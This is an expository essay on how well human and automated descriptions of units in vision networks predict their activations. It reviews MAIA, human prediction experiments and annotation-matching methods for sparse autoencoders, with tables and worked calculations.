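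Looking at more of the images that activate the neuron most wouldn't help much to show whether it responds to feathers or to birds, because most photographs of feathers are photographs of birds. A researcher needs pictures that contain one without the other, such as a feather duster or a plucked chicken.

Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MAIA in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* and tested how much generating new pictures can add to a unit's top images. They trained a ResNet-18 on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed tends to appear against its own kind of background. If a unit's top images all show one breed in the snow, it is impossible to tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog or to the snow. MAIA could generate pictures of the same breed in other places and of other breeds in the snow. It examined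 50 units in the final hidden layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background.

Shaham and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to those 22 units, using the same biased pictures, and tested it on pictures that paired the breeds with different backgrounds. It was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network, which used all 512 units, and an average of 70.5% for classifiers fitted to 22 random units from the same 50. No person captioned these units, so this isn't a direct comparison with human labels. But it shows that experiments can reveal differences between units that top images may not show, and that these differences can matter for the network's accuracy.

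Even a correct description of what makes a unit fire doesn't show whether the network uses the unit's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that features whose top images look coherent may have no causal influence on what the model does next.

### Eight researchers with the agent's tools

The captions in MILANNOTATIONS came from workers who looked at each unit for about 30 seconds and could not run experiments. Shaham and colleagues collected much more careful labels from eight interpretability researchers, who were given MAIA's instructions and tools and wrote programs to experiment on each unit. The researchers needed a median of seven rounds per unit, and as many as 39 for difficult ones.

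The study covered 100 units each from ResNet-152, DINO and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image model. MAIA and MILAN described all 300. The experts described a quarter of the units in each layer, with one expert per unit.

Shaham and colleagues didn't treat the experts' descriptions as correct. They scored all three kinds of description by how well they predicted the unit's behaviour on new pictures:

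1. A fresh copy of GPT-4 read each description and wrote prompts for seven pictures that should activate the unit and seven that should not affect it. Three descriptions gave 42 prompts per unit.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 matched each description with the seven prompts from this pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
3. An image generator drew the pictures, and the researchers recorded the unit's activation on each.

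A good description should lead to high activations on the matching pictures and low ones on the neutral pictures. For each layer, the table gives the average activation on matching pictures minus the average on neutral pictures, calculated from the published figures. A negative number means the neutral pictures activated the units more.

| Network and layer | Units | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
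| ResNet-152, first convolution | 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-152, block 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-152, block 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| ResNet-152, block 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| DINO, layer 1 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| DINO, layer 3 | 5 | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| DINO, layer 5 | 20 | −0.16 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| DINO, layer 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
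| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 4.65 | 7.12 | 9.70 |
| DINO, layer 11 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.88 |
| CLIP, block 1 | 10 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| CLIP, block 2 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| CLIP, block 3 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, block 4 | 40 | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

In the later layers, the experts usually did best, often by a wide margin. Their descriptions of units in layer 9 of DINO separated the two kinds of picture twice as well as MILAN's. But in five of the earlier layers, the experts' descriptions separated the pictures slightly in the wrong direction. Their labels would have been a poor ground truth for those layers, even though the experts were trained researchers with plenty of tools.

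There is little evidence for any single layer. A quarter of five units is about one unit, and the five layers with negative scores contain about 17 expert descriptions in total. The test also doesn't adjust for differences in how strongly units fire, so one unit with large activations can dominate an average.

The test may also be unsuited to early layers. A unit that detects edges will respond to almost any picture, including a "neutral" one of a red bus, and GPT-4 can't easily write a prompt for a picture that contains only a certain kind of edge. MILAN and MAIA also scored close to zero in these layers, which fits this explanation. The first convolution of ResNet-152 is an exception, perhaps because many of its units respond to plain colours, which an image generator can produce.

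Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is often on par with the experts. For ResNet-152, pictures matching the experts' descriptions produced an average activation across layers of 4.15, compared with 3.50 for MAIA's descriptions and 2.99 for MILAN's. For CLIP, MAIA scored slightly higher than the experts, at 3.41 to 3.29. For DINO, the published averages are almost equal, at 1.97 for the experts and 1.93 for MAIA. But weighting the figures for DINO's individual layers by the number of units gives the experts an average of about 2.75, so their lead may be larger than the published averages suggest.

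This scoring method fails to penalize descriptions that are too narrow. Top-image ratings have the opposite weakness because they measure only recall. If a unit responds to all cats and the description is "black cat", GPT-4 writes prompts for seven pictures of black cats, all seven activate the unit, and the description gets a perfect score. MAIA sometimes describes units too narrowly. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any image in the dataset, and it settled on an overly specific description without testing alternatives.

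That may be why MAIA can match experts here and still have some of the lowest correlations in the marking study. If the experts' descriptions are too narrow in the same way, they might also score poorly under marking. Scoring the roughly 75 expert descriptions at $2.16 each would cost about $160 and would show how good careful human labels are on the same scale as the programs' labels.

### Units with a known answer

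A researcher can compare an expert's description of a hidden unit with the unit's activations, but not with the correct description, which nobody knows. Shaham and colleagues therefore built 85 artificial units whose correct descriptions are known. In each, an object detector looks for whatever a short text names, and the detector's confidence serves as the unit's activation. A second program outlines the object so that the unit's top images have highlighted regions like those of a real unit.

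Some of the units respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others imitate polysemantic units by responding to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. A third kind responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

MAIA and MILAN described all the artificial units, and experts described a quarter of them. For each comparison, ten Mechanical Turk workers saw the unit's true label with two of the descriptions and chose the description closer to it. For a unit whose true label was "tail", for example, they chose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

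| Comparison | How often workers preferred the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA and MILAN | 73% |
| Experts and MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA and experts | 53% |

The paper describes MAIA's labels as slightly preferred over the experts', with a margin of error of only about 0.1 percentage points, which is hard to believe. A quarter of the 85 units is about 21, so there were roughly 210 judgements, about 10 for each unit. Even if these were all independent, the margin would be about 7 points, so the 53% preference for MAIA's labels could easily be chance.

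Forced choice also can't show how often the experts were right. Workers have to pick one description even if both name the true concept or both are equally wrong, and in either case the result will be close to 50%. Asking workers whether each description names the true concept would have given an error rate for expert labels, which anyone who uses such labels as ground truth needs to know.

The artificial units probably also make human labelers look more accurate than they are. The units' concepts come from MILANNOTATIONS, so a person has already named each one after looking at pictures. Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can't imitate units that respond to edges, or to a pattern such as the spokes shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. People are more likely to mislabel such units.

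The output units of a classifier also have a known correct label, their class name. The tests of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect on such units measured only the programs' accuracy, because no people captioned the same units. Researchers could easily measure human accuracy by showing workers the top images for each of ResNet-50's 1,000 output units and counting how often their captions match the class. Many of the failures would probably come from missing vocabulary, since few people can name 100 breeds of dog.

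Good captions for output units wouldn't guarantee good ones for hidden units, because training doesn't push hidden units towards concepts that already have names. Even for an output unit, the class name is only what the network was trained to detect. Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to look for kinds of picture within a class to which ResNet-152 gave lower probabilities. MAIA found them for some classes, but for others, such as flagpoles, the network behaved uniformly. If the unit for a class responds weakly to some of its members, the class name describes the training goal better than it describes the unit.

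The dataset's labels are another source of error. ImageNet gives each photograph one class, although many photographs contain several things. If a photograph of a dog on a sofa is labeled only "dog", a worker who says it contains a sofa is right, but a test based on the class labels would count that answer as a mistake.

### Predicting activations without words

A bad caption can mean either that the person didn't understand the unit or that they couldn't put it into words. Some experiments separate the two by asking for a prediction instead of a caption. People see examples of what a unit responds to, then predict which new image will activate it.

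In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), people saw nine photographs that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, and chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The units came from GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time, where chance was 50%. When the reference images were synthetic, optimised by a program to activate the unit as much as possible, they were right 82% of the time.

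With only one example image instead of nine of each kind, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. People therefore learn a lot from seeing several examples and from seeing what does not activate the unit. The MILANNOTATIONS workers saw 15 images that activated the unit but none that failed to activate it.

Borowski and colleagues ran a second experiment with 23 people and found no significant difference between those who had experience with convolutional networks and those who didn't. This is reassuring about using crowd workers, at least for matching pictures. It doesn't show that lay people can recognise an ibex or a tumour, because participants never had to name anything.

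The 92% is close to an upper limit, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to let people do as well as possible and took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on a much larger scale. They tested 767 units in nine models and collected 76,000 responses that passed their checks from more than 1,900 participants. People were right about 80% of the time with natural examples, with little difference between models.

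Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the models, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method. They kept the same example images but drew the new photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range. At the first step, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of the dataset did. But accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

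The researchers found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extremely strong responses. Such a cluster might have explained the drop, since the examples would then have illustrated different behaviour from the test images. People had learned something that held for the strongest images and not much further. Units that were easy in the original task didn't reliably stay easy in the harder one, so a clear set of top images is a poor guide to whether people understand the rest of a unit's behaviour.

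A caption that a person writes from strong examples alone is unlikely to describe the whole unit if people who have seen nine strong and nine weak examples still can't predict which of two new images activates it more.

### How much of the success is elimination

People can pass the two-choice task without knowing what a unit responds to. If all the weakly activating examples show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other must be the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the exact middle of the unit's range. These middle images give almost no information about the unit, so anyone relying on them should have scored 50%.

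Participants scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from a vision transformer. Both scores are significantly above chance, so some of the accuracy in the earlier studies came from elimination, and more of it did for ResNet-50 than for the vision transformer.

The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, with the transformer further above its baseline. That depends on how one corrects the scores. If people either know the answer or fall back on elimination, the share of trials on which they know it is

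(score − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

This gives (83 − 60) / 40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6) / 46.4 = 56.9% for the transformer, which are nearly the same. With either correction, people understood the units on far fewer trials than the raw scores of about 80% suggest, even with the easiest test images.

These experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a measure of how similar two images look. Colin and colleagues report that the measure correlates with the human results, and that the differences it finds between models come mainly from a minority of very hard units, which they link to superposition. Researchers could use the measure to find units that people are likely to label unreliably before paying anyone to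 label them. Because it predicts how well people would do on the task, it has the same limits as the task.

### Where, what and how sure

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tests that participants could not answer by elimination. They ran both tests on features from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw nine top-activating images with heatmaps and a synthetic image. In one test, they clicked on the part of a new image where they thought the feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

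The researchers scaled the clicks so that 50 means a spot of average activation. They measured agreement between people's descriptions with MPNet cosine similarity, the metric also used to compare machine descriptions with MILANNOTATIONS.

| Model | Clicks (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
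| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located them worst and agreed least about what they were. A researcher who used annotators' confidence to decide which model's labels to trust would have chosen the wrong model. Zimmermann and colleagues found that when people saw natural examples, their more confident answers were more often correct within nearly every model, but confidence doesn't seem to be a reliable way to compare models.

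The models whose features are active in small, well-defined regions did best on both tests. The rank correlation between this property and the click scores was 0.91, though with only six models. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that showing people top images works for features confined to one place but may fail for others. If a feature depends on the whole scene, highlighting part of the picture can lead an annotator to name the wrong thing.

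### Matching features to labels that people have already made

Researchers can look for units that match existing human annotations instead of asking people about a unit. The annotators never saw the units, so their labels don't depend on a unit's top images. Klotz and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. They used CUB, which contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labelled objects.

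Their method turns each feature into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every image that activates it, and compares the list with the annotations for an attribute. Since an autoencoder may split one concept between several features, the method builds a small group:

1. Pick the feature that best matches the images with the attribute. (Klotz and colleagues recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a later feature can supply what the first one misses.)
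2. Set aside the images that this feature covers, and pick the feature that best matches the remaining ones.
3. Count the attribute as present wherever at least one feature in the group is active, and stop when another feature no longer improves the F1 of the whole group.

Suppose 100 photographs show a bird with a striped belly. The first feature is active on 50 of them and on 5 other photographs, which gives an F1 of 0.65. The second covers 40 of the remaining 50 and adds 5 more errors. Together they cover 90 of the 100 with 10 errors, which raises F1 to 0.90. A third feature that adds 5 correct photographs and 30 errors would lower F1 to 0.81, so the method leaves it out.

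A feature can match a human label well because of a coincidence in the dataset. For example, if birds with striped bellies mostly sit in trees, the features matched to "striped" might respond to branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one attribute changes, such as a solid breast becoming spotted. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. If the matches are correct, this edit should switch on the features matched to "spotted" and switch off those matched to "solid".

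The score for this test is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in the features for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" features switch on in 50 of 100 pairs and off in 5, the first average is 0.45. If the "solid" features switch off in 40 pairs and on in 10, the second average is −0.30, and the score is 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75.

Klotz and colleagues also ran a control that the early caption scores lacked. They applied their measures to an untrained autoencoder and to random activations, both of which should score badly. The score for matching annotations dropped clearly, and the score from edited images fell almost to zero. Three established measures failed this check on at least one dataset, and under one of them the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones.

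The results also show that a feature can match correct human labels across thousands of photographs by responding to something other than the labelled property. For one common type of autoencoder on the bird photographs, increasing the number of features up to 2,048 improved the match with annotations, but the score on edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, autoencoders with better matches did no better on edited images, and they tended to do worse when the method allowed only one feature per concept. The annotations were the same throughout, so careless annotators don't explain the gap.

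Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and detail of the annotations limit their matching. If a feature responds to wet feathers and nobody annotated wetness, it will match either nothing or something misleading. Network Dissection has the same limitation with the Broden dataset. The edited images don't solve this problem, because researchers only edit attributes that are on the annotation list.

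### What a description is for

Despite all this, there is a good argument for keeping people as the standard, because they are the ones who read the descriptions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents automated interpretability as a way to replace slow manual analysis and still give human-readable explanations. A formula with 15 concepts might predict a unit's activations very well but explain little if no reader can keep it in mind.

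This argument shows that people must judge whether a description is understandable, but not that they can judge whether it is true of the unit. Readers might find "birds" clear and all approve it after seeing the top images for the unit that responds to feathers. They would still wrongly predict that the unit ignores a feather duster.

It is better to have people read the description and predict what the unit will do. Borowski and colleagues describe this kind of test, in which people guess a model's behaviour from an input and an explanation, as a common way to evaluate explanations. People still have to interpret the words, but their predictions are checked against what the network actually does. The marking study comes close to this. Its workers' mistakes add noise, but a description can't score higher just because they like it.

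Some of the usual objections to human labels are more serious than others. Lack of expertise is a practical problem that researchers can fix by hiring people who know the subject. For example, a worker who writes "goat" for a unit that responds only to ibex has seen the right animal but doesn't know its name. Agreement was higher among the researchers who marked images themselves, which suggests that careful annotators can remove much of the noise.

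The lack of a single right answer matters most for captions. "Chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" may all be true of the same unit's top images, so a vote can't settle which is best. But they predict different responses to other images. If the unit also fires for a piece of rope, "long, thin objects" is the better description, even if two of the three workers wrote something else.

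Misleading top images and polysemantic units are more serious problems, because better annotators can't fix them. For such units, the human caption is a hypothesis, and an automated label that disagrees with it may be right. Showing people images from the whole range of activations would help with polysemantic units, and edited images would help to determine whether a unit responds to feathers or to birds.

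Researchers could test the existing human captions in the same way, by showing people only the caption of a MILANNOTATIONS unit and two photographs, and asking which photograph activates the unit more. Using photographs from the 99th percentile of activation and below, as well as from the extremes, would show how well each caption predicts weaker activations. Testing the captions of 100 units would cost about $360, based on Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate. Running the same test on the programs' descriptions would compare them with the human captions without assuming that either is correct.
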